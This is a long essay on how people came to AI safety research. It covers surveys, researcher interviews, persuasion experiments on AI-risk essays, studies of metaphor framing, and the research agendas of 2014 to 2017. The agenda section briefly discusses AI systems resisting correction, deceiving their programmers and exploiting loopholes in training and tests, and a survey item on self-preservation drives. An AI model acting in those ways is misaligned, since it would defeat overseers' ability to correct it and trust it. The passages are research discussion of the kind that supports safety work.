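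Bostrom's work introduced fewer respondents to AI safety than classes at school or university did, which surprised Rose. Those classes, almost all of them in philosophy, introduced about 4% of respondents, or roughly nine people. Hardly anyone in the sample started with *Superintelligence*, yet many later said that Bostrom had mattered.

### What respondents credited afterwards

Rose measured influence in several ways. Before seeing a list of options, respondents chose the four things since they became teenagers that had most increased the good they expected to do. They then rated each item on a list of 34 organisations, written works and meeting places. Rose gave an item 1 point if it had helped slightly, 3 if it had helped and 10 if it had helped a lot, and deducted matching amounts for harm. Finally, respondents picked the three items from the list that had helped most.

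The writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer scored near the top on most of these measures, as did 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. By the respondents' own account, each writer had done about as much for them as a whole organisation.

How much credit went to written work in general depends on what it had to compete with.

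| What respondents could credit | Share that went to written work |
|---|---|
| Organisations, written works, and groups or forums | 20% to 30% |
| The same, plus particular people they had dealt with | About 15% |
| Anything at all, including family and temperament | About 6% |

The first two figures come from Open Philanthropy. The third follows from them, since Rose could match only 38% of respondents' 867 entries to a particular organisation, work, meeting place or person, and 15% of 38% is about 6%. The third figure somewhat understates the effect of reading, because an entry such as "conversations about AI" may go back to a book that someone in the conversation had read. But all three figures include books on other subjects, such as Singer's on poverty and animals.

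Urban's blog, Wait But Why, was not among the 34 items on the survey's list. Rose looked through the open answers for anything important that the list had missed and called the blog the "most dark-horse-like result", although it was important to just a few respondents. Its absence from the list hurt its results. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second on the measures that showed people the list, and thirteenth or fifteenth on those that relied on memory. Some of Bostrom's lead over Urban may therefore come from his being on the list. Still, very few respondents mentioned Urban, even though they had hours to think about what had changed their lives.

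This fits the view that the older arguments mattered more than the posts that retold them. It also partly fits the view that jobs and colleagues mattered most, since organisations received 60% to 70% of the credit in the first comparison. OpenAI employees tended to say that their employer had increased the good they expected to do. That may be true, but employees are likely to speak well of their employer either way.

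The measures of influence don't distinguish between kinds of influence, which limits their use here. A respondent who said Bostrom "helped a lot" might mean that the book gave them a reason to care about AI, a research problem, or something to discuss with a future employer. Rose didn't need to separate these to find out what made people more useful.

### Surveys of wider groups

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, regularly surveys the effective altruism community, whose members work on poverty and animal welfare as well as AI. Its *EA Survey 2020* reports that, among people who got involved that year, 17.1% had first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew, 16.5% from 80,000 Hours and 15.2% from a podcast. Of the podcast group, 59% named the writer and podcast host Sam Harris, who had therefore introduced about 9% of that year's newcomers to effective altruism.

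The Harris figure is a useful comparison because it shows that one popular source can supply a noticeable share of a year's intake and that a survey can detect it. Harris had interviewed a founder of effective altruism and publicly pledged to give money away, so his listeners heard about charity before joining a movement concerned with it. Nothing comparable turns up for Urban. Two years later, 34 of the more than 3,500 respondents to Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022* said they had first encountered effective altruism through a blog other than Slate Star Codex, which had its own category. Wait But Why was among the top three blogs they named, but all 34 together make up only about 1% of the sample.

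Popular media played a much larger role in a survey closer to AI safety. In early 2021, AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, surveyed people interested in AI safety. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, the organiser inferred from when the answers arrived that about half of the respondents came from the audience of Robert Miles, who explains AI safety in YouTube videos.

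The estimate shows that by 2021 Miles could reach a lot of people who were considering work on AI safety. Urban was no longer the obvious popular route into the field, if he ever had been. But the estimate doesn't show that Miles recruited half of the field. When a popular presenter tells viewers about a survey, many of them will fill it in, including some who discovered AI safety elsewhere and others who will never work on it.

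Most machine-learning researchers had not come to AI safety at all. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher, interviewed close to 100 of them in 2022, seven years after Urban's series appeared, and *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that only 39% had heard of AI alignment. This suggests that the popular accounts had limited reach among the people best qualified to do the research, though some who did not recognise the word "alignment" may well have read the thought experiment about a machine that turns everything into paperclips.

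*Predicting research interest in AI alignment* examined the interviews further and concluded that researchers would be more likely to take up an alignment project if someone showed them a concrete problem related to their current work, and that general philosophical ideas were not enough. If that is right, a popular account could convince an established researcher that superintelligence is dangerous and still produce no research, because the researcher would not know where to begin. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate coursework or professional experience in machine learning, including some safety researchers, and found that many still had little exposure to AI safety's core concepts.

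The most relevant survey remains unpublished. Apart Research, which runs AI safety research events, wrote a questionnaire for people in the effective altruism and rationality communities, and later offered to privately share results from 70 respondents on what had "converted" them. Even good results might have been hard to interpret. When the questionnaire first circulated, one reader replied that they had picked up AI safety gradually and had never discovered it on a particular day. If a survey asks people like that how they started, they have to choose a starting point, and it is easier to choose a memorable story about nanobots than many forum posts read over time.

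### Eleven researchers' histories

Longer interviews avoid some of this problem because they show what came after the first contact. Nonlinear's *How to become an AI safety researcher* (2022) is based on interviews with eleven people with different jobs in the field. They were not a random sample, and all had some familiarity with effective altruism or the rationality community. Three named *Superintelligence* as particularly influential on their decision to work on AI safety, and three named 80,000 Hours.

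In seven of the eleven histories, the person encountered something by Bostrom, Urban or the LessWrong circle before deciding to work on safety. This is good evidence for the critics' first premise, that people entered through the popular accounts or the writings behind them. Urban appears once, in the history of Ondrej Bajgar, who studied mathematics. Bajgar read *The AI Revolution* at university, became convinced that AI would be radically important, and began to teach himself machine learning, though not safety in particular. He then took a job at IBM Watson, working on systems that understand text.

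The job sent Bajgar to large AI conferences, where he gradually became worried that the field was moving fast while people paid little attention to the long-term effects. He joined a research scholars programme at the Future of Humanity Institute and two years later started a doctorate in machine learning at Oxford. Although Urban had brought him into AI, he turned to safety some years later because of what he saw of the AI industry, an influence that a survey asking only about first contact would miss.

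Bostrom's readers changed direction more abruptly. Alex Turner read *Superintelligence* in 2017, while doing a doctorate on another AI topic. He concluded that safety was a big problem, studied a lot of mathematics from MIRI's research guide, and won an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. He then changed his research topic and supervisor. Another interviewee, Stephen, moved from biology to statistics and machine learning after reading the book. Scott Emmons already wanted to be an academic and had become interested in utilitarianism through Singer. Bostrom and 80,000 Hours led him to pursue that career in AI safety.

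Turner's case is the most informative about research problems. Bostrom's book gave him a reason to join the field, and MIRI's guide then set out what he should learn. An institute can pass on its agenda this way to people someone else recruited, and the critics could fairly say that Bostrom's readers were likely to end up reading MIRI's guide. But the influence partly wore off. Turner later told McLean that Bostrom's account of reinforcement learning was misleading.

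Other researchers were interested in a related problem before they came to AI safety. Vael Gates came from neuroscience through an interest in computational models of cognition. John Wentworth knew about AI safety at university but didn't give it much attention. He spent five years as a data scientist and grew fascinated by what it means to be an agent, at first with no thought of AI. He quit his job in 2018, and that year MIRI researchers published a series of posts on agents that are part of the world they reason about. The series strikingly resembled some of his own work. Readers of popular accounts were therefore not the only people who chose abstract questions about ideal reasoners.

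Ethan Perez's case supports the view that tools and careers decide what researchers work on. He had entered mathematics competitions in high school, studied computer science and was looking for a useful way to apply his skills when he found that 80,000 Hours recommended machine-learning research. He enjoyed his first project and went on to a doctorate. *AI Safety via Debate*, a technical proposal in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, drew him further into safety. Dan Hendrycks started with a book of moral philosophy and a friend's suggestion to go into AI. He chose deep learning when most safety researchers were interested in reinforcement learning.

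Ramana Kumar learned about existential risk from LessWrong, which he read from its early days while doing a doctorate on computer-checked proofs. A MIRI workshop led to a collaboration that won a grant from the Future of Life Institute, whose first grants Musk had funded. By then DeepMind was setting up a safety team, and Kumar joined in its second round of hiring. Yudkowsky's essays started him on this path, but he probably would not have had the same career without the workshop, the grant and the job.

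### Before Bostrom's book

Some people were worried about AI well before the accounts of 2014 and 2015. In *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, one of them recalls being close to the middle of the AI safety community from at least 2009, before any prominent AI companies existed.

David Krueger believes he was the second person ever to enter AI research largely out of fear of human extinction. According to his 2026 memoir, The Real AI's *Diary of a Doomer*, he met a fan of Ray Kurzweil when he started at Reed College in 2007, who convinced him that the creation of AI would be the most important event in history. Krueger still assumed AI was about a century away. Urban later took a similar message from Kurzweil.

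Krueger changed his mind in late 2012, when he tried Geoffrey Hinton's online course on neural networks. Hinton's team had just won the leading image-recognition competition by a wide margin. Krueger was even more impressed by a network that wrote text one letter at a time, because it invented plausible new words. He had not known which subject to study, but within an afternoon he was sure he had to join a deep-learning group.

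It took both a popular idea and an impressive demonstration to bring Krueger to AI safety. The idea persuaded him that AI mattered, but for five years it gave him nothing to do, until the demonstration made it urgent. He never fully accepted the argument that a superintelligence would necessarily want to take over. He expected people to build dangerous systems through recklessness and competition, which is a very different worry from the one in the story of Turry.

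In 2013 Krueger began a master's degree at the University of Montreal and found that most of his colleagues had not thought about the danger. When somebody asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, he answered that it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. Then *Superintelligence* came out, newspapers simplified its arguments, and researchers were annoyed. Krueger's supervisor, Yoshua Bengio, played down the danger on the radio and sent the broadcast to the group's mailing list, which started a discussion of 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

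Krueger thinks his colleagues would happily have ignored the subject for much longer if the press had not made them defend themselves. On this account, Bostrom's book and the articles about it got the subject onto the Montreal laboratory's mailing list by irritating researchers, without having to convince any of them. Someone who was already convinced could then argue about it there.

### The people who went to build AI

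Bajgar spent his first years after university improving IBM's software, and he is surely not the only reader who went to work on AI after hearing that it would be the most important technology in history. Sam Altman claimed a much larger effect of this kind on Twitter in February 2023, writing that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in artificial general intelligence, had helped DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took the goal seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. By then, Yudkowsky had spent about two decades warning that artificial general intelligence could kill everyone.

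Altman was partly teasing an opponent, and he is not a neutral judge of who deserves credit for the industry. But he co-founded OpenAI, so he is a good witness to why its founders started it. An ambitious reader can draw two lessons from a story about a machine that could cure ageing or end humanity, that AI is dangerous and that nothing else matters as much. Readers struck more by the danger may go into safety, while those struck more by the importance may want to build the machine, perhaps believing they will be more careful than their rivals.

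This makes recruits harder to count. Some people who went into ordinary AI work because of these accounts later moved to safety, as Bajgar did, and others built the models that safety researchers now study. Surveys of the safety field don't count the second group. If that group is large, the accounts may have influenced alignment research mostly by speeding up the development of models to experiment on.

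The companies also hired people without doctorates in machine learning. In a reply to Nonlinear's interviews, a reader counted 24 technical staff at Anthropic, an AI company that employs many safety researchers. Twelve had doctorates, nine of them in physics and none in machine learning, although the company soon hired two people with machine learning doctorates. Most of these staff must have learned the tools of machine learning because they wanted to work on AI safety or wanted the job.

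### Routes in 2025 and 2026

Newcomers today are more likely to enter the field through an organised programme. MATS Research, whose fellowship pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees described a shortage of senior people to supervise juniors. Even organisations with money to spend could not take on everyone who was good enough, so they hired people who needed little supervision.

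Employers had stopped trusting ordinary credentials. The best evidence about a candidate was having worked with them directly, or a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they knew. Academic references were nearly useless because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Fellowships became important because they let employers watch someone work for three months. Some employers thought this was too short to tell whether a fellow could do independent research, while others wanted four-week trials so that they could see more people.

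For technical work, most employers wanted what MATS calls Iterators, people who can quickly run experiments within a research programme that someone else designed. These newcomers have little say in which problems they work on. Two fellows with the same mentor will probably spend the summer on the same sort of experiment, even if one arrived after reading Urban and the other after a statistics course. The popular accounts could still matter indirectly, since people who came in around 2015 are now old enough to be mentors. A majority of the technical organisations expected that within two years they would place more value on people who invent new research programmes, as AI takes over more of the routine work.

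Some advice to applicants is more encouraging. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), which drew on answers from AI safety employers, told readers that they did not need ten years of experience or a niche skill set, and that initiative and a willingness to learn were often enough. It also pointed them to more than 300 vacancies. Both accounts could be accurate, because employers can have many openings and still reject most applicants, but the managers MATS interviewed give a better idea of an applicant's chances.

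In a survey about AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course on alignment, the great majority of the 61 respondents said they would next look for a job, internship or fellowship. Only two planned to seek their own funding. People who take such positions will mostly work on their employer's problems, whatever the course had them read.

Urban is still on such lists. BlueDot Impact's course has a recording of his part one, which it says explains why progress might accelerate much faster than people expect and how a system could rapidly improve itself from human level to superintelligence. Part one includes the ninety-minute climb, but the staircase, the story of Turry and the survey in which most experts thought a fast takeoff unlikely are all in part two. A student who stops after the recording therefore hears Urban's timetable without the evidence he reported against it.

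## What readers believed after reading these accounts

In 2016 Scott Alexander tested part one of Urban's series on readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex. He wanted to know which essay on AI risk would best convince newcomers, and whether online essays change anyone's mind about a complicated subject. He published his findings as *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*.

More than 3,000 people took part, and the last digit of their birth date determined which of five essays they read. Four were about AI risk: Urban's part one, a draft of Alexander's own introduction to superintelligence, and essays by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen. The fifth, by Sean Carroll, was about whether we live in a simulation and served as a placebo, because reading any long essay may change how people answer questions.

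Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about 10% of readers felt fairly sure who had written the account they read. His main question, chosen in advance, was "Overall, how concerned are you about AI risk?", answered on a scale from 1 to 10. About half of the participants answered it both before and after reading. The others answered only afterwards, so that they would not just adjust an earlier answer. Whether participants had answered beforehand made little difference to the results.

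Concern rose by an average of 0.5 points on a ten-point scale. The four essays on AI risk raised concern significantly more than the placebo did, but did not differ significantly from one another. A month later, about two thirds of the increase remained. Alexander also asked people to rate how likely each step in the argument was, again on a ten-point scale.

| Claim | Average before | Average after |
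|---|---|---|
| People will invent human-level AI before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Human-level AI will become superintelligent within 30 years | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Human-level AI will become superintelligent within one year | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| A superintelligent AI would turn hostile | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| A hostile superintelligence would defeat humans | 6.8 | 7.1 |

The claim about one year comes closest to Urban's takeoff, though a year is far longer than his ninety minutes. Readers found it only slightly more likely after reading, and it remained the claim they doubted most. Alexander found little evidence that any of the four essays did better than the others on any step, even Urban's on speed. This surprised him a little, because the essays emphasised different steps. He suggested that people who became more worried in general may have raised all their answers, though the data were too noisy to be sure.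 If so, the essays would have made readers more worried without giving them a particular picture of the danger.

Only about 2% of Alexander's readers had never heard of the debate over AI risk, and 60% knew it at least fairly well, so they were not a general audience. For most of them, the experiment measured the effect of reading one more essay. Many also dropped out: a commenter counted 3,627 people in the first survey and 2,347 in the follow-up. Those losses cast doubt on how long the effect lasted, but not on the initial rise, which Alexander measured in one sitting. Another commenter thought that people might have raised their answers out of politeness, since they could tell what the essay was meant to make them believe.

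Alexander's experiment can't isolate the effect of the pictures, because it compared finished essays that also differed in length, tone and argument. It didn't test a version of Urban's post without the ninety-minute climb, and nobody was assigned part two, which contains the staircase and the story of Turry. Cantor's essay comes closest to a plain version, though it includes a parable about a machine that makes paperclips. Readers complained that it was dry and academic, and one gave up in the second paragraph. Cantor pointed out that it was about a fifth as long as the others and only slightly less persuasive, which weakly suggests that vivid writing adds little.

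An average across readers is also a poor guide to recruitment, because a research field needs only a few of them. Roughly 700 people in the experiment would have read Urban's post. If one reader in a thousand became a researcher because of it, those 700 could easily have included none, but an audience of 300,000 would supply 300, about half the September 2025 count of researchers at specialist organisations.

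### Whether the choice of argument matters

People who don't read blogs about AI might react differently. In 2024 AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round, and described the results in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated again. One argument was a control. AI Impacts introduced it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but it claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

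In the main round, the ten real arguments raised the estimates by about 1.3% on average. 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average estimate was already 24%.

Two of the real arguments did worse than the paragraph about music at getting people to raise their estimates, and participants rated eight of the real arguments less compelling than that paragraph. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then lowered their estimate from 26% to zero. Many answers were probably close to random, so a small average rise is weak evidence that people understood an argument and accepted it.

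The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand. One, as described in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, is that people who broadly agree on good outcomes today might choose catastrophic ones if they had much more power. Another was about speed, but AI Impacts grouped it with the human processes, so it is different from Urban's machine climbing the staircase. Arguments about AI as a second species and about human inferiority, which are closer to Urban's pictures, raised estimates less. But only about 45 people read each argument in the main round, so the order could easily be due to chance.

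Presentation seemed to matter at least as much as content. In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. In the main round, the appeal to expert opinion did worst. A commenter noticed that the argument gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction. That was below the participants' median of 11%, so it may have pulled their answers down.

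Noah Wilson reported much more dramatic results from a pilot study of 100 Americans. After reading one of four texts for about three minutes, 79% said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. But Wilson had no control text and did not measure concern beforehand. Participants had to judge how much the text had changed their own minds, which makes it easy to give a polite answer. A fifth of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives.

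Wilson's texts presented the danger in different ways, including an analogy for superintelligence, a story in which people gradually lose control, and an explanation of literal goals and instrumental convergence. The story increased concern most and the explanation increased it least, but the differences were not statistically significant. If a larger study confirmed them, it would be evidence against the idea that people need to read about a sudden takeoff to become worried.

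Experts were harder to persuade. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 people, randomly assigning them one of four texts and asking about nine beliefs before and after they read it. The texts included an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose for its vivid, emotional scenario of the near future. The baseline was a Wired article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk.

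Field found no significant effect of any text, but only 87 people continued past this part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so the study could have missed a small or moderate effect. Respondents reacted similarly to Aschenbrenner's scenario and the Wired article, and they considered Russell's excerpt the most plausible. One respondent dismissed the assigned reading as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

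### Newcomers and experts

If popular accounts give newcomers their picture of AI, they should affect newcomers more than people who already know the arguments. Alexander's results are unclear on this. Concern rose by 0.8 points among the roughly 1,000 readers who were only slightly familiar with AI risk, compared with 0.5 overall, but he did not consider the difference meaningful.

The difference was much larger at a Harvard event on 11 March 2026, where Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, such as that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions afterward.

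*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. Their average estimate of the probability that AI will cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The question asked them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. These figures exclude the one person who had never heard of the subject.

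| How much people had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups gave similar estimates before the event, so newcomers didn't move more simply because they had started out less worried. Afterwards, the people who knew least tended to give the highest estimates, and their confidence had also risen most. People with little knowledge of the field became both more worried and more certain within about an hour, as critics of the popular accounts would predict. The same pattern would also be expected if Soares had a good argument that the experts had already taken into account.

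There was no control group, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed after a talk on something else. Everyone had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and their average estimate was already about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in 2023, though Kestin and Soares had worded their question differently. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If those who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the true change would be smaller.

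Field also compared experts by how well they knew particular ideas. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 8% knew Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition that well. For scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check, it was 23%. Experts who knew these terms tended to be more worried. For example, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

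Some experts may be sceptical of AI risk because they don't know the research, as Field suspects, but people who are already worried also have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge and would be both familiar with the terms and concerned about the risk. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that catastrophic risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

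People can accept the idea of instrumental convergence without being familiar with the term. In the same survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name, yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. They could have picked up this belief from a popular account, a film or their own reasoning, and the survey had no question about its source.

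### Crime as a beast or a virus

Psychologists have come closer to isolating the effect of an image by changing one metaphor in a text and leaving the rest alone. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in a fictional city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city, with identical statistics. Asked what the city should do, 74% of the beast group suggested more policing or punishment, compared with 56% of the virus group. The others mostly wanted to address causes such as poverty and poor schooling.

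Only 3% of the students said the metaphor had influenced them, and most credited the statistics instead. If pictures of superintelligence also influence people without their noticing, surveys of AI safety researchers could miss that influence. For example, a researcher might credit a supervisor or a technical paper because they have forgotten the picture of the staircase.

Another of their experiments is even more relevant to research agendas. Thibodeau and Boroditsky told people they could investigate only one of four issues before advising the city: schools, the economy, the police or the prisons. In the beast group, 40% chose the police or prisons, compared with 22% in the virus group, so a single word apparently changed what people wanted to find out. The metaphor had no effect when it came at the end of the paragraph instead of the beginning, which suggests that metaphors influence people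 most when they read them before the facts.

Other psychologists had trouble getting the same results. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) describes four experiments in which people ranked policies, with an added version that simply called crime a problem. In the largest, with 1,026 participants, the average on a scale from 0 for reform to 2 for enforcement was 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the problem, so the metaphor made no significant difference. In the two experiments that measured opinions beforehand, people favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever version they read. Alexander may have seen something similar when four different essays on AI risk all raised concern by about the same amount.

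Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, attributed the effect's disappearance to one of the policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, which people saw as closer to enforcement in 2011 but closer to reform by 2014. When they reclassified that answer, the metaphor's effect reappeared in the largest experiment's data. Reclassifying answers after the results are in makes it easier to find an effect that isn't there. But they also found the effect in a new experiment with 521 people, who chose only between street patrols and education.

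A German study was similarly ambiguous. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, found the expected difference among 115 students and graduates, but only when they excluded people who proposed equal amounts of reform and enforcement. They also used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. The result would not have been significant at the usual threshold with the more common two-sided test. None of these replications repeated the experiment in which people chose what to investigate.

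*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants. Compared with a text without a metaphor, one with a metaphor moved people an average of 0.11 standard deviations in the direction the metaphor implied. If you pick one person at random from each group, the one who read the metaphor will be further in that direction about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The older *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor: A Meta-Analysis* found an effect of about the same size on attitudes.

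The average effect was 0.04 for metaphorical words but 0.22 for texts built around a metaphorical idea, such as an election as a contest of military strategy. Urban's staircase is closer to the second kind, because he uses it to organise a whole argument. But for topics in science and education, the effect of such ideas fell to 0.11. Brugman and colleagues found hints that journals were more likely to publish studies with larger effects, so the true averages may be lower.

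These experiments mostly used short texts and measured opinions soon afterwards. Urban's readers spent much longer with his pictures, and those who joined the field heard similar ones from colleagues for years. This could strengthen the effect, or weaken it, since colleagues also supply objections and other metaphors. In a review of framing research, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) conclude that framing's effects are "not inevitable", because people can always reframe an issue for themselves.

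### An experiment on choosing research problems

These studies of AI risk measured changes in concern, beliefs or support for regulation. None tracked which research problems readers later chose. The research on metaphor gives little reason to assume that such changes lead to action. Brugman and colleagues found a larger effect on beliefs than on attitudes, and no significant effect on what people intended to do. None of the 91 studies measured actual political behaviour.

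The crime experiment in which people picked an issue to investigate could be adapted for AI safety. An introductory course could recruit people with technical training who have not yet chosen a research topic, and randomly give each of them one of four texts of equal length:

1. The case for a sudden takeoff, with the staircase, the climb in ninety minutes and the ants.
2. The same case in plain prose, with the same claims about speed, intelligence and goals but no pictures.
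3. A plain case for worrying about a takeoff that lasts decades.
4. An essay on an unrelated subject.

Each student would then choose one of eight projects to work on for a month. Some would be theoretical, such as specifying a safe goal or designing an off switch that a machine has no reason to resist. Others would involve monitoring existing models or training them from human feedback. Every project would need enough supervisors, or students might choose one because it had a vacancy. The organisers would ask about takeoff speed only after students had chosen, so that the question could not influence their choice. A year or two later, they would check what the students were working on.

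If the pictures lead people towards theory, the first group should choose theoretical projects more often than the second. If beliefs about speed matter and the pictures don't, the first two groups should choose similarly and the third should differ. If skills and jobs determine project choice, all four groups should choose alike, and a student's degree should predict the choice better than the assigned text does.

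The experiment would need about 100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 40% versus 22%. For an effect of 0.11 standard deviations, it would need about 1,300 per group, more than 5,000 in total. That is over eight times the number of full-time technical researchers in the 2025 tally, so only a very large course could run an experiment of that size. Most of its students would also have used chatbots for years, whereas Urban's readers in 2015 had much less experience of AI to compare with his pictures.

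## What the research agendas of 2014 to 2017 assumed

Nobody has run such an experiment, so the best evidence of why researchers chose their problems is their research agendas. Four matter most for the years when these pictures of superintelligence were spreading. Mallah (2017) borrowed heavily from all four to map the field for the Future of Life Institute, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also builds on them.

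Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI wrote the earliest of the 2014 to 2017 agendas, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), which poses mathematical problems about ideal reasoners. MIRI introduced it on 23 December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. Soares and Fallenstein argued that where mistakes can kill people, "it is crucial that the theory come first".

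In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) set out the research that the 2015 open letter called for, on topics ranging from unemployment and driverless cars to superintelligence. They argued that the long-term research was justified if the chance of human-level AI was merely "non-negligible", just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire.

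*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out a second agenda for MIRI, about systems that learn. It raised the concern that "smarter systems can better find loopholes in training procedures and test regimes". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues), published a month earlier, selected problems that were "ready for experimentation today".

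Five questions show how closely each agenda fits the pictures:

1. Do the authors expect a sudden takeoff?
2. Do they think people will get only one attempt?
3. Do they expect somebody to write the machine's goal by hand?
4. Do they expect one system to dominate all others?
5. Do they expect to learn much from existing AI?

Someone who planned research from Urban's posts alone would answer yes to everything except the question about existing AI.

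### Takeoff and the trustworthy successor

Soares and Fallenstein thought people would probably build a generally intelligent system that then created a superintelligence or became one, rather than design a superintelligence directly. The outcome would depend on how well the original system judged its successors. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that engineers can check that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but that checking an artificial general who has to run a whole war is a different problem, because a general can come up with strategies nobody expected.

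A system that builds a smarter successor has the same difficulty. It can't work out in advance what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. The system has to trust its successor on more general grounds, such as the way the successor reasons. Soares and Fallenstein call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after Vernor Vinge. They began with agents that rely on proofs, because people use formal logic when they need very reliable software, such as autopilots.

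Suppose both agents use the same logical system, T, and act only when T proves that an action is safe. To trust the successor's proofs, the original agent needs to establish, for every statement P, that

if T proves P, then P is true.

A result in logic called Löb's theorem rules this out. T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" for a particular P only if T can already prove P. If T could prove it for every P, T would prove every statement, including the statement that a lethal plan is safe. An agent that argues "my successor reasons as I do, and my reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound" ends up contradicting itself. It can trust a successor that uses a weaker logic, but then each generation has to use a weaker logic than the one before. Soares and Fallenstein had only partial solutions, in simplified models. They also reported that many of the same obstacles appear in early attempts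 to replace proof with probability.

This problem fits Urban's staircase, which his machine climbs by repeatedly improving itself. It matters more the faster the machine climbs. People can examine each successor before it builds the next if a generation takes a year, at least while they still understand it, but if a generation takes an hour, the machines have to do the checking. Soares and Fallenstein don't say how long takeoff will last. They thought their work would be useful whether smarter-than-human systems arrived "in ten years or in one hundred years", but that is about when the systems arrive, not how fast they then improve.

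Soares and Fallenstein used Good's intelligence explosion mainly to decide which problems people could leave to machines. They argued that almost any intelligent system has reason to improve its own vision, so it could safely take over research on computer vision, but that a system with reason to deceive its programmers can't be trusted with research on preventing deception. In the revised version of their agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, they moved the explosion to a footnote. They also weakened a claim that theory would make aligned systems easier to design, changing "drastically easier" to "markedly easier". They kept the same six research topics, which suggests that the rest of the argument did not depend on the explosion.

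The other three groups relied even less on assumptions about takeoff. Russell and colleagues treated an intelligence explosion as something to investigate. They quoted a panel of AI researchers from 2008 and 2009 that reported "overall skepticism" about the idea but wanted people to define it better and study it. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) explained that the machine-learning agenda would help most if advanced AI was fairly near and descended fairly directly from existing methods. Both conditions are compatible with a slow takeoff. Amodei and colleagues made no forecast about takeoff, but they expected systems to become more autonomous and to act in more complicated environments.

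### A single attempt

Urban's phrase "one and only one shot" does not appear in any of the four agendas, but both MIRI agendas contain a similar idea. Soares and Fallenstein assumed that "mistakes in the initial version are inevitable" and asked how to build a system that would help its programmers fix them. Since a powerful system might resist correction, its makers can fix mistakes in its goal only if they have already made it accept correction. Soares and Fallenstein thus narrowed the idea of a single attempt to one part of the problem, making the system accept correction.

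Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees that "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes". They illustrated the difficulty with an old parable in which an army trains a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the American tanks under cloud, so the network learns to recognise the weather instead.

One approach is KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which the system keeps every hypothesis that fits the pictures so far. In the parable, one hypothesis is about the type of tank and another is about brightness. When the system sees an American tank in sunshine, the two disagree, so it asks a person instead of guessing. Under demanding conditions, it needs only a limited number of questions and makes no critical errors. One of the hypotheses has to be right, and efficient versions exist only for simple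 sets of hypotheses.

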